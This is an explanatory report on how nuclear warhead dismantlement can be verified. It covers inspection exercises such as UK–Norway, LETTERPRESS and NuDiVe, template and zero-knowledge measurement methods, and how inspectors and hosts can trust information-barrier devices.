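Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction, which left a weak point whenever the pit moved between buildings. Attaching and checking the seals took a long time, and the glitter was hard to photograph in awkward corners. The seals might be adequate for a short visit, but over a longer period a host could use the resources of a state to find a way around them. One suggestion was to enclose whole containers or work areas in tamper-indicating boxes, which would reduce the number of seals needed.

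Some shrouds covered tools that staff needed during dismantlement, so inspectors could not seal them shut. A shroud could have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded container for carrying material away. Inspectors could check a building more easily if they could walk all the way round it, but earth piled against the walls might conceal a cavity.

Torland did not have enough staff to both guard and help the inspectors. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. More escorts would have helped, but where safety rules limit how many people can be in a building, each extra escort can take an inspector's place. The governments suggested assigning escorts to particular activities or areas, so each would need to know only the relevant part of the agreement.

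### December 2010: a less helpful host

Security in the Norwegian exercises had been light. For a more realistic test, the teams moved to an AWE site in the United Kingdom and swapped roles. British weapons and defence staff now played Torland, and the Norwegian team playing Luvania included former chemical weapons inspectors. The building was in a low-security area not involved in real dismantlement, but AWE's security team added the kind of checkpoints, searches and shrouds that a weapons plant might use.

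According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, the planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The inspectors arrived expecting a detailed briefing, building plans and access to every relevant area. On the first day they negotiated, and got little of what they wanted:

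| What Luvania asked for | What Torland answered |
|---|---|
| Maps and building plans | No, because the layout was part of the site's physical security |
| A satellite-navigation reading to confirm the location | No, and Torland's own staff could not take one either |
| Details of how the weapons would travel | No information about vehicles or timetables, and no watching |
| The container's construction | No, because the container helped to protect the weapon |
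| Background radiation readings | Not yet, because they might reveal what went on in the building |
| A trial of seals on a container | Yes, if Torland's staff attached them |

The visit to the building took place on the second day. Torland limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing explosives and radiation safety rules. These limits also made the visitors easier to guard. The Norwegians took "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, but Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing therefore took up a significant part of the 75 minutes. The inspectors had to keep to marked walkways, and only one of them could approach the container to check the seals.

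The seal trial tested a way to make host-supplied equipment more trustworthy. Torland presented a selection of seals, and the inspectors chose two sets at random. They took one set away and destroyed it in testing, and the other went on the container. The host could not predict which seals would end up in which set. In an invented example, a host presents 20 seals, the inspectors test five and use one, and a test always exposes a doctored seal. The host's best strategy is to doctor three, which gives it only about an 8 percent chance of getting a doctored seal onto the container without any turning up in testing.

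That protection works only if nobody swaps the seals after the selection. Torland's staff carried the second set in a clear plastic bag that the inspectors were supposed to watch, but both sides lost sight of it at times on the way to the container.

The inspectors finished their visit with little confidence in its results. Without plans or freedom to move, they could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material. They did not know how the container was built, so they could not judge how well a seal or a radiation measurement would work on it. They also knew too little about the room to be sure the host could not fool a detector there. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a second working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the inspectors therefore never developed a suitable inspection strategy.

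The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections more convincing. But the site, the teams and the level of security had also changed since 2009, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the host's attitude. The planners had also set out to make security as intrusive as possible. The exercise is better evidence of how secrecy obstructs inspection. Torland prevented a measurement by withholding facts about the container and the building, and did not need to hide anything about its bomb to do so. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a study of British verification research, reports that the visit was a turning point for the Norwegian participants, who came to see that the security problems their British colleagues had described were genuine.

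The 2015 paper suggests treating different kinds of secrets differently. A warhead's design stays sensitive whoever is guarding it, but a host that reveals how it protects a building can change the protection afterwards. The paper also recommends several preparatory visits and detailed written procedures, because a helpful host may not stay helpful. At a 2011 workshop, delegates from 12 states without nuclear weapons discussed building a plant for verified dismantlement. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* records their view that such a plant might help, but that it would very likely cost too much and weapon designs would still need protection.

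### From cobalt to plutonium

The information barrier began as a simple device because its designers assumed that complex electronics would be hard to check. They also assumed that neither side would trust equipment it had not helped to develop. AWE built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built another to the same design. A germanium detector measured the gamma rays, and a battery-powered electronic unit compared their energies with those of cobalt-60. The unit showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red light if it did not. It then deleted the data.

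The inspectors used this version in June 2009. In the exercise's scenario it confirmed weapon-grade plutonium, but it actually only had to recognise cobalt-60, which is easier. Cobalt-60 has two prominent gamma lines that are far apart, whereas a plutonium test has to separate the overlapping signals of several isotopes and compare their strengths.

After 2010 the team adapted the barrier to plutonium. The new version checked that plutonium was present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The Trilateral Initiative's isotope test used the inverse ratio, so its maximum of 0.1 would correspond to a minimum of 10 here. The team wrote two versions of the software to find out which would be easier to authenticate.

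In autumn 2012 the team took the barrier to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotope ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. The team used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample under laboratory conditions.

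Those error rates do not transfer directly to an inspection. In a laboratory, the operators know each sample's true ratio, so they can recognise a wrong answer. An inspector would see only the light, and a red light could mean the wrong material or an unlucky measurement of an item close to the threshold. According to the 2015 paper, this was the remaining challenge, and the barrier was a research tool that had worked only in a laboratory.

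In 2010 the two governments hoped to add a test for a minimum mass, but *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) still lists only two attributes, the presence of plutonium-239 and the isotope ratio. Without a mass test, a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium might pass as readily as a pit. The project ended in 2016, when the team published the complete design, the software and the performance data online.

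Plant judges that the collaboration did more for mutual understanding than for technology in its early years. The United Kingdom could go further with the United States, which is also a nuclear-weapon state. In 2011 the two countries monitored a dismantlement at Burghfield, AWE's warhead assembly plant, using a detailed mock-up that contained real fissile material and simulated explosives.

### The Quad

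In 2015 the United Kingdom, Norway, the United States and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its main exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons store, and used casings and containers from a retired British bomb. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes the exercise as covering the period between the removal of warheads from deployment and their delivery for dismantlement. The UK–Norway inspections had begun when the Odin bomb arrived at the dismantlement plant. LETTERPRESS inspectors practised following weapons through storage and transport before that point, and also checked whether a site's declaration was complete.

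The inspectors found that reviewing photographs and other records by hand was slow and difficult. Some of the equipment, including electronic door seals and a device that compared radiation templates, protected its data with cryptographic keys. Inspectors could check these on the spot and considered the immediate result a great benefit. The exercise did not include authentication of the equipment, so it left open how inspectors would know that they could trust such a device's output.

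*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) concludes that states with and without nuclear weapons can both contribute to this kind of verification. Outsiders have less information about the Quad's work than about the UK–Norway exercises. Plant found in 2019 that the Quad partners had published no comparably detailed report.

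### IPNDV and NuDiVe

The United States launched a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), in December 2014. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* lists 28 participating countries, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia attended the first phase as observers but did not join the second. In late 2019 the partnership compared measurement techniques at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre. *Results of the SCK CEN exercise for disarmament verification* describes the test material as reactor fuel containing up to 14 percent plutonium, so this was another test on real plutonium but not on weapon components.

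France and Germany organised two dismantlement exercises for the partnership, both called NuDiVe, at the German research centre in Jülich. The first, in September 2019, involved about 30 experts from 13 countries, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, and focused on inspection procedures. The second, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment, but its inspectors concluded that they could not confirm the dismantlement.

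The organisers' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a plan in which a radioactive source imitating about 50 grams of plutonium stood in for the warhead's fissile material. Inspectors had five security cameras, detectors at the exit and a gamma camera to search the dismantlement room for hidden sources. Before dismantlement began, a template device compared the warhead's radiation with an earlier measurement. The host computed a hash of the photograph and video files, and the teams read it out to colleagues in the inspectors' office. Those colleagues could recompute the hash when the files arrived to check that they had not been altered on the way, but this could not show whether the cameras had recorded everything.

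The chain of custody broke in the minutes after the simulated disassembly. The agreed procedure was to seal the container holding the fissile material immediately, in the room where it stood, but the teams decided to deal with the other containers first. The hosts then proposed attaching the electronic seal in the equipment room because they mistakenly thought they needed a terminal there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader, and the unsealed container was moved to a room that nobody had searched for radioactive sources or hidden exits.

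Several other things then went wrong. One of the two cameras covering the equipment room failed for a few minutes. The seal's terminal had technical problems, and the host's technicians brought in a replacement that had not been declared authenticated. The inspectors complained that only one of them was present when the seal went on. They could not rule out that a host who leaned over the container had removed something. Nobody had swept the cart beneath the container, so they also could not rule out that someone had stuck material to it.

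The hosts accepted that the container should not have moved, but remained confident that no material had gone missing. They may well have been right. The inspectors had no evidence of theft, but they could never rule out that it had happened during one short period. A new recording of the sealed container, made afterwards with the template device, could help show whether the contents changed from then on, but not whether they had changed before.

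The evaluators blamed poor communication, insufficient preparation during the pandemic and the practice of leaving an inspector alone, and said that a two-person rule should have applied throughout. They also found participants did not know the detailed procedures well enough to rely on the short checklist. Evaluators had asked for more flexibility after the 2019 exercise, but in 2022 they asked for stricter adherence to procedures because the teams had improvised at the one stage where a mistake was almost impossible to repair.

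In March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners tested a simpler kind of measurement at Menzingen, Switzerland. Their approach is based on removing nuclear weapons from their delivery systems, and inspectors check that nuclear material is absent. UNIDIR (2023) reports that the measurements found neither nuclear material nor significant shielding in an empty container, and detected an anomaly in one that held depleted uranium. Measuring an empty container can't reveal a weapon's design, but the inspector doesn't learn where the weapons have gone.

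## How can a warhead be recognised without being described?

The inspectors in the Norwegian exercises followed a radioactive object through a dismantlement plant, but they could not tell whether it was an Odin bomb. To recognise a warhead, an inspector needs a test that real warheads pass and substitutes fail, and the host needs that test not to reveal the design.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two broad kinds of substitute for a real warhead. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but uses cheaper material, such as reactor-grade instead of weapon-grade plutonium. A geometric hoax has the right materials in a useless arrangement, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of a precisely made shell.

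### What attributes and templates would accept

An attribute test, such as the Trilateral Initiative's test for plutonium, stores nothing secret and can be set up without a real warhead. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) gives this as a main reason why attributes had been the preferred method. It also points out a drawback, which is that the host knows exactly which substitutes will pass once the thresholds are fixed.

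Measurement error also limits how tight the thresholds can be. In 1999 Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a portable attribute device called TRADS, which used a single gamma detector to estimate a minimum plutonium mass. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, reports that the mass threshold might have to be set well below the actual mass.

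With a template, the two sides do not have to agree on what defines a warhead, because the device accepts any item that resembles the reference item closely enough. A template also makes it much harder to build a substitute that passes. However, the stored measurement is secret, and the parties may have to keep it for years while preventing the inspector from reading it and the host from altering it.

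The table compares how the two methods would treat some possible substitutes. It assumes that the attribute device tests the three Trilateral attributes and that the template is made from the gamma spectrum of one warhead type. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, not from test results.

| Item presented | Attribute test | Template test |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-grade plutonium in the right shape | Rejects it | Rejects it if the spectrum differs enough |
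| A plain ingot of weapon-grade plutonium above the minimum mass | Accepts it | Rejects it if the spectrum differs enough |
| A real warhead of another type | Accepts it if it meets the thresholds | Probably rejects it |
| A real warhead with some plutonium removed | Accepts it if enough remains | Depends on the tolerance |
| A copy of a reference item that was itself a fake | Depends on what the fake contains | Accepts it |

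Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that three template systems tested at Pantex, the American dismantlement plant, clearly distinguished different weapons and components, which supports the entry for warheads of another type. Telling apart individual items of the same type was very difficult. A template can therefore help establish an item's type, but it is poor evidence that a warhead at the plant is the same one that left the missile base.

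### How TRIS makes and compares a template

Pantex has used templates since 1994 to confirm the identities of pits in closed containers. That system did not have to hide anything from foreign inspectors. Sandia adapted the method for arms control in the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Seager, Mitchell and colleagues describe in detail in their 2001 paper of the same name.

TRIS uses a sodium iodide crystal, which gives a blurrier gamma spectrum than the germanium detectors used for isotope ratios. Operators first measure the background with a tungsten shield in front of the detector. The device then calibrates its energy scale using two gamma peaks from a small amount of thorium inside the detector assembly. After measuring the reference item, it subtracts the background and sorts the counts into 17 broad energy bands. Those few numbers and their uncertainties make up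 the template.

A digital signature protects the template from changes. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and TRIS combines the two into a private key that neither side knows. TRIS signs the template with this key and stores the signed template on a memory chip. The key is lost when the power goes off. TRIS also issues a public key that can check the signature but cannot create one. The chip can stay with the host because an altered template would fail the check. This protection depends on TRIS itself being genuine.

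At a later inspection, TRIS checks the signature, measures the new item and compares the two sets of numbers. For each band it divides the difference by the expected uncertainty and squares the result. The average of these squares is approximately the reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/*n*) × Σ ((*x* − *t*)/σ)²

Here *x* is the new count in a band, *t* is the template's count, σ is the uncertainty and *n* is the number of bands. If the item differs from the template only by random noise, the average should be close to 1. TRIS confirms the item if the average is below 4.

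The uncertainty includes an allowance for differences between genuine items of the same type. Seager's 2007 table gives an allowance for each of 16 bands. It is 1 percent for the band with uranium-235's main peak and 20 percent for the band with a peak from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The comparison leaves out two bands that are too variable or too sensitive to calibration errors.

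These allowances largely determine how far a substitute can differ from the template and still pass. In an invented example, the uranium band has 50,000 counts in the template and 49,000 in a new measurement. Counting noise and the 1 percent allowance together give an uncertainty of about 590, so the gap adds 2.9 to the sum of squares. The americium band has 10,000 counts in the template and 9,000 in the new measurement, but its uncertainty is about 2,000, so the same gap of 1,000 counts adds only 0.25. Averaging also helps a host that can match most of the spectrum. With 14 bands in use, one could be off by seven standard deviations and the item would still pass if the others matched exactly. Tewell says that finding out how tight the tolerance can be would require measuring many like and unlike items.

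TRIS signs the template as a whole, so the host can't later reveal part of it to build confidence. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template on a punched card instead. The prototype uses 12 energy bands. The inspector records a hash of the card, which commits the host to its contents much as a hash could commit a developer to a weight file. The inspector might be able to guess twelve counts with a known total by trial and error, so the host adds arbitrary data to the card before hashing it. If the parties later agree, they can cover the card with a mask that exposes only some of the holes, for example to show that the count in one band is below 8,192.

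The team tested the comparison on a solid 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. They set a threshold that a true item should fail about once in 1,000 measurements, and the ball passed all 100 measurements. This suggests that the device rarely rejects a true item, but not that it would catch a false one. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge ways to defeat passive detectors like this one. They suggest using such detectors as a first check and making more demanding measurements on items chosen at random.

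Sandia has continued to develop TRIS. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with modern computing hardware and the same basic template-matching method.

### The first warhead

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the template since TRIS made it, but not that the object TRIS measured was a warhead. If the host presented a dummy at that point, every copy of the dummy would pass from then on. The UK–Norway exercises set aside this initialization problem, but templates make it more pressing because one successful deception at the start would corrupt every later comparison.

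One way to get a genuine reference warhead is to let the inspector choose it from weapons in service. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site, where the inspector would pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. The host could not predict which missile the inspector would choose, and putting dummies on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent.

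A panel of weapons-laboratory scientists examined this idea in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, note that an inspector could still suspect the host of having installed a fake in advance. They propose taking several warheads from a large group of missiles and checking that they match. If 10 missiles out of 100 carry identical dummies, an inspector who picks one warhead has a 10 percent chance of getting a dummy as the reference. An inspector who picks five has only about three chances in a million of getting all dummies, and about a 42 percent chance of getting a mixture. A mixture would expose the fraud if the comparison can distinguish dummies from real warheads.

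Matching cannot reveal a dummy if every missile in the group carries the same one. The inspector then has to rely on the judgement that no state would disarm itself to deceive an inspector. That judgement is reasonable for a missile force on alert, but it does not help with warhead types that the host has retired or keeps only in storage, because there is no deployed example to choose from.

Evidence of provenance could fill part of this gap. Serial numbers, maintenance records and deployment history make the host's claim more credible, although the host also writes the records. Tewell mentions attribute measurements as another way to support the choice of a reference item. These would rule out an empty shell, but not a dummy containing enough weapon-grade plutonium.

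The 1997 US Department of Energy study suggested making a template from several items. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the host would gather objects it declared to be of the same type, and the inspector would choose a few. A computer would check that their spectra were similar enough and store the average under two locks, one for each side. The host could not steer the inspector towards one specially prepared object. But if all the objects were dummies, the computer would store a template of a dummy.

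Unbroken custody from the point of deployment shows that the item in front of the detector is the one that was on the missile. Without it, a host could let the inspector choose a real warhead and then swap it on the way to the measurement. But the custody record would have to cover removal, transport and storage, and participants in the 2022 NuDiVe exercise lost confidence in a container within minutes. Keeping the record would also bring inspectors into the daily work of the armed forces. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American negotiator, points out in the foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) that any measure applied to Russian bases would apply to American ones too. If it slowed operations too much, the US Air Force and Navy would find it unacceptable.

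The Department of Energy study also considered a way to link a particular warhead to its parts without relying only on seals. The host would irradiate the warhead with neutrons just before dismantlement, which would split some of its nuclei and leave a mixture of radioactive products. These decay at different rates, so their proportions in the recovered parts would show when the warhead was irradiated. According to Anderson and colleagues, the study found this to be the only radiation technique clearly specific to an individual weapon, though it needed more research. A host could presumably defeat it by irradiating a spare pit at the same time. Even a successful match would not show that the original object was a warhead.

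### Measuring without recording the secret

TRIS records a secret spectrum, which must then be protected. Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a measurement that would never record the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explained it with marbles in a 2012 paper. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. The host then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly held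 the same number. The inspector cannot work out that number without knowing how many marbles were in the buckets at the start.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) developed a version for neutrons in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A source sends neutrons through an item to an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image of the interior, like an X-ray. But before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up for those a true warhead would block. When a true warhead is placed in the beam, the old and new counts should add up to the same total at every detector.

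Suppose a detector would count 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. Glaser (2015) reports that the 2014 simulations used this total; the other numbers here are invented. A true warhead lets through enough neutrons for 3,200 counts at this point in the image, so the host preloads the detector with 1,800. Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, so the inspector should see about 5,000, plus or minus 71. A substitute that lets through only 2,900 gives a total of about 4,700, which is 4.2 standard deviations low. A true item would give a count this low only about once in 90,000 measurements.

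The inspector sees a total of 5,000 whether the host preloaded 1,800 and the warhead added 3,200, or the host preloaded 4,000 and the warhead added 1,000. The random variation in the total must not reveal the split either. If the host preloaded exactly 1,800 counts every time, only the warhead's 3,200 would vary, and the standard deviation would be 57 instead of 71. With enough measurements, an inspector could calculate the warhead's secret count from that spread. Preloading with a neutron source avoids this because the preload then varies randomly too, and the total has the same spread however it is divided.

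A host could still tailor a preload to a fake. The inspector therefore waits until the host has prepared the detectors before choosing which set to use on each item. With one trusted reference warhead and one fake, a cheating host needs a different set for each, and the inspector has a 50 percent chance of assigning them to the wrong items. If every wrong assignment is detected, the host has about a 3 percent chance of getting through five rounds without being caught.

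Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the argument to larger groups. With *n* items including the reference, the host's best strategy is to make all the others fakes. It escapes if the one genuine preload happens to land on the reference, which has a chance of 1 in *n*, or if the test misses a mismatch. If β is the chance of missing one, the host's chance of escaping is at most

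1/*n* + β × (1 − 1/*n*).

For ten items and a β of 10 percent, this comes to 19 percent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 percent.

The secret is least protected when a measurement goes wrong. Marleau and colleagues note that any result other than a flat image reveals part of the preload, which is the negative of the secret image. In the example above, if the neutron source stopped halfway through, the detector would read 1,800 plus 1,600, or 3,400. An inspector who knew that half the exposure was missing could calculate the preload of 1,800. If the item stood slightly to one side of its expected position, its internal edges would show in the image. Small errors like these could also add up over many inspections, even if each result looked flat.

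The threat of exposure may discourage a host from cheating, but an honest host would suffer the same exposure after an accident. It also makes the equipment harder to check, because an inspector would want to see it reject a false item, and a rejection reveals the preload. The panel suggested mixing the detectors in a box before reading their counts, so that the inspector would know that some counts were wrong but not where they came from. It was unsure whether the spread of the counts might still reveal information. Letting the host see the results first would prevent leaks, but the host could then hide a fake by withholding a bad result.

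### Seven detectors and a set of metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory using glass tubes filled with gel and tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in place until someone compresses the gel. The tubes can therefore add up several exposures without electronics, which removes one opportunity for tampering.

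The reference item was an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. The team placed seven detectors in a row behind it and measured it ten times to work out the preloads. They then tested five arrangements and added up ten exposures for each, with an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The score in the table measures how far the seven totals were from the expected value. A true item should score about 7.

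| Arrangement under the hood | Score | Chance that a true item would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than one in a thousand trillion |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Less than one in a thousand trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The true item produced a flat image, and the larger changes were obvious. The replaced cube was borderline. It would fail if the parties accepted a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but pass if they insisted on 1 percent. Longer exposures should make such differences clearer, and the team called for tests with higher counts.

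The experiment supports the physics of the method but does not show that it works on warheads, because it used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy. Vavrek and colleagues also object that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes, and in some cases different elements, in much the same way. A well-chosen substitute could therefore produce the right image. Measurements at other neutron energies might expose the substitute, because isotopes differ in how readily they undergo fission.

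### A hash made of metal

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed a method that is sensitive to isotopes and hides the result with a physical object instead of a preload. They call this a physical hash. Vavrek and colleagues, from the same MIT group, built an experiment to test it.

The method sends a beam of high-energy photons with a broad range of energies through the warhead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb photons at a few precise energies and then re-emit them in other directions, so any uranium-238 in the warhead removes some photons at its own energies from the beam. The beam then hits a foil that also contains uranium-238, and detectors measure only the photons coming from the foil. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the fewer photons at these energies reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's signal.

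The host keeps the make-up of the foil secret. In simplified form, the strength of one peak in the foil's spectrum is

*S* = *f*(*X*) × e^(−*aD*),

where *D* is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, *X* is the amount in the foil and *a* is how strongly the nuclei absorb at that energy. The function *f* describes how the signal grows with the amount in the foil. An inspector who measures *S* cannot work out *D* without knowing *X*, since a thick warhead with a thick foil can give the same signal as a thin warhead with a thin one. But if the same foil gives the same peaks for two warheads, they probably contain the same amount of the isotope along the path of the beam.

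The stand-in warhead was a layer of depleted uranium about 3 millimetres thick between two sheets of plastic, which represented explosives. For the hoax, the team replaced the uranium with lead, matching the mass per unit area to within 1 percent. They compared each object with a template:

| Object | Difference in the uranium signal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
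| Lead in place of the uranium, two measurements | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker version, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Thicker version, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have flagged every hoax and passed the genuine object. The team suggests a threshold of five for parties whose priority is avoiding false alarms, but the half-replaced object would have passed at that level. Uranium and lead looked nearly the same across most of the spectrum, which suggests that an ordinary radiograph would have missed the swap.

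Real warheads are much thicker than these objects, and the isotopes of most interest give weaker signals. With the laboratory's equipment, measurements would take several orders of magnitude longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million, with a stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three, could detect a lead substitute in 15 to 20 minutes for one uranium warhead model. The hardest plutonium model would take about five hours. These times are for a single orientation, but a host could fool a measurement from one orientation by arranging the right amount of material along the beam, so the method calls for several random orientations. The experiment did not test this kind of hoax.

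The physical hash is also not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a spectrum. An isotope usually produces several peaks, and each gives another equation with the same two unknowns, *D* and *X*. With enough peaks, an inspector might solve for both. The remedy is to place extra plates of warhead material, whose thickness the inspector doesn't know, in the beam with the warhead. The inspector could then infer at most the combined amount, which is an upper limit on what the warhead contains.

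*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a related experiment that uses slower neutrons and a secret filter. It estimates that 1 to 2 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in the filter would make the upper limit too loose to reveal anything useful.

### Why the reference item remains

Both methods show that two objects match, but not that either is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the items a host had ever declared could match one another and still be empty containers. If the preloads were also uniform, the images would be perfectly flat. The panel saw no way to avoid including an independently authenticated warhead in the comparison.

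The preloaded detectors need a trusted reference warhead at every inspection, whereas TRIS needs one only once, provided that nobody can alter the stored template. The inspector's confidence in the detectors comes from being able to pair any set of them with the reference, so the parties would have to keep that warhead under joint custody for as long as the inspections continued. With the physical hash, they could compare later items with the spectrum from the first measurement, but they would have to guard the foil instead. Marleau and colleagues asked whether a zero-knowledge test could compare an item today with a reference from years earlier, and left the question open.

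Some recent work relies more on tracking warheads than on recognising them. Pomper and colleagues propose giving each warhead a "passport" with a cryptographic identifier and a record of its movements. Inspectors would compare these records with data from the trucks, containers and handling equipment that warheads need. The cryptographic system that Perry and Zhukov described in 2025 serves the same purpose. Pomper and colleagues make direct checks for the presence of a warhead optional, and rate all such checks as highly intrusive.

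A host that wanted to pass off a dummy as a real warhead would have to move and store it like one for years, and keep its equipment data consistent with the deception. This makes cheating harder, but a dummy that entered the system on the first day could still have a complete and consistent passport.

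## How can both sides trust a device that shows only a verdict?

An inspector who checks a warhead with TRIS or another information barrier sees little more than a lamp. The lamp is evidence about the warhead only if the device works as agreed, and the two sides fear different faults. The host fears a leak, such as a hidden transmitter, a memory chip that keeps the spectrum after the power goes off, or a malfunction that displays raw data. The inspector fears that the device will show a green light for a dummy warhead. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, use the field's terms for the assurances each side wants. Certification assures the host that the device will not leak the host's secrets, and authentication assures the inspector that the device is genuine and gives true results.

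### The last pair of hands

Either side can easily trust a device it supplies itself. An inspector who brings a device from home can be confident that it measures correctly, but the host can't be sure that it contains no transmitter. A host that builds the device and never lets it out of sight can be confident that it contains no transmitter, but the inspector can't be sure that the verdict is real. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser says that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the surroundings, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

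The two sides could examine the device together before using it, but whoever is alone with it afterwards could still alter it. During an inspection, the device is in the host's guarded building. Once the device has measured something secret, the host has a further reason to keep it, because some component might hold traces of the data. But the inspector would like to take it apart to look for alterations. Kütt and Glaser think high confidence in a result could require such access, and they report that no device has ever satisfied both sides at once.

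A single light also gives the inspector little to check. A physicist looking at an ordinary gamma spectrum can see whether the peaks are in the right places, whether the background is plausible and whether the detector is drifting. An information barrier hides all of this. A device with its detector unplugged and its green lamp wired to the battery would show the same ten green lights as a working device that had measured ten real warheads.

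### Checking a closed box

The random selection that the Norwegian inspectors used for seals in 2010 could also work for whole devices. For example, the host could build ten identical units, and the inspector could pick one for the inspection and three to take home and dismantle. Those three have never been near a warhead, so releasing them reveals nothing. If dismantling always exposes an alteration, the host's best plan for cheating is to alter two of the ten. This gives it about a 13 percent chance that the unit in use is altered and the three dismantled units are clean.

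The value of random selection depends on how reliably the examination that follows finds alterations. If each examination had a 30 percent chance of finding the alteration, the host could alter eight of the ten units and escape detection about 36 percent of the time. Some alterations are hard to find. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and did not change the layout, and the alteration was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

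If both sides design the device together, they can check any unit against the same drawings. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that the parties agree on a full specification covering the data the device collects, every step of the analysis, and all the hardware and software. They say it should also account for the site where the device will be used, since the host's safety and security rules may limit how anyone can set it up or retrieve it. A shared design settles what the device is supposed to do, but a particular unit may still differ from the drawings.

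The UK–Norway barrier was also modular, which made it easier to examine, and its electronic unit used standard commercial parts. An inspector could swap one module for an identical one from another batch and see whether the results changed, or take a single board away for testing instead of the whole machine. Modules can also help contain secret data. The Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, an American prototype, analysed its measurements on a computer running Windows XP but passed the results through a separate barrier built around a simple 8-bit microcontroller. This helps the host, which can concentrate on the one small part through which data leaves. It helps the inspector much less, because a false result from the Windows computer would pass through a working barrier unchanged.

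The inspector tests the complete device with reference materials, some that should pass and others that should fail, and a working device must get them all right. The Russian AVNG sorted its plutonium sources correctly in 2009. However, a device with a hidden switch could pass every test and give false results only when the host triggered it with a radio signal, an unusual sequence of button presses or a particular time of day. An inspector can make cheating harder by mixing test items with real ones in identical containers, so that the operators do not know when to trigger the switch. That is difficult in a nuclear plant, where the host's staff move every container.

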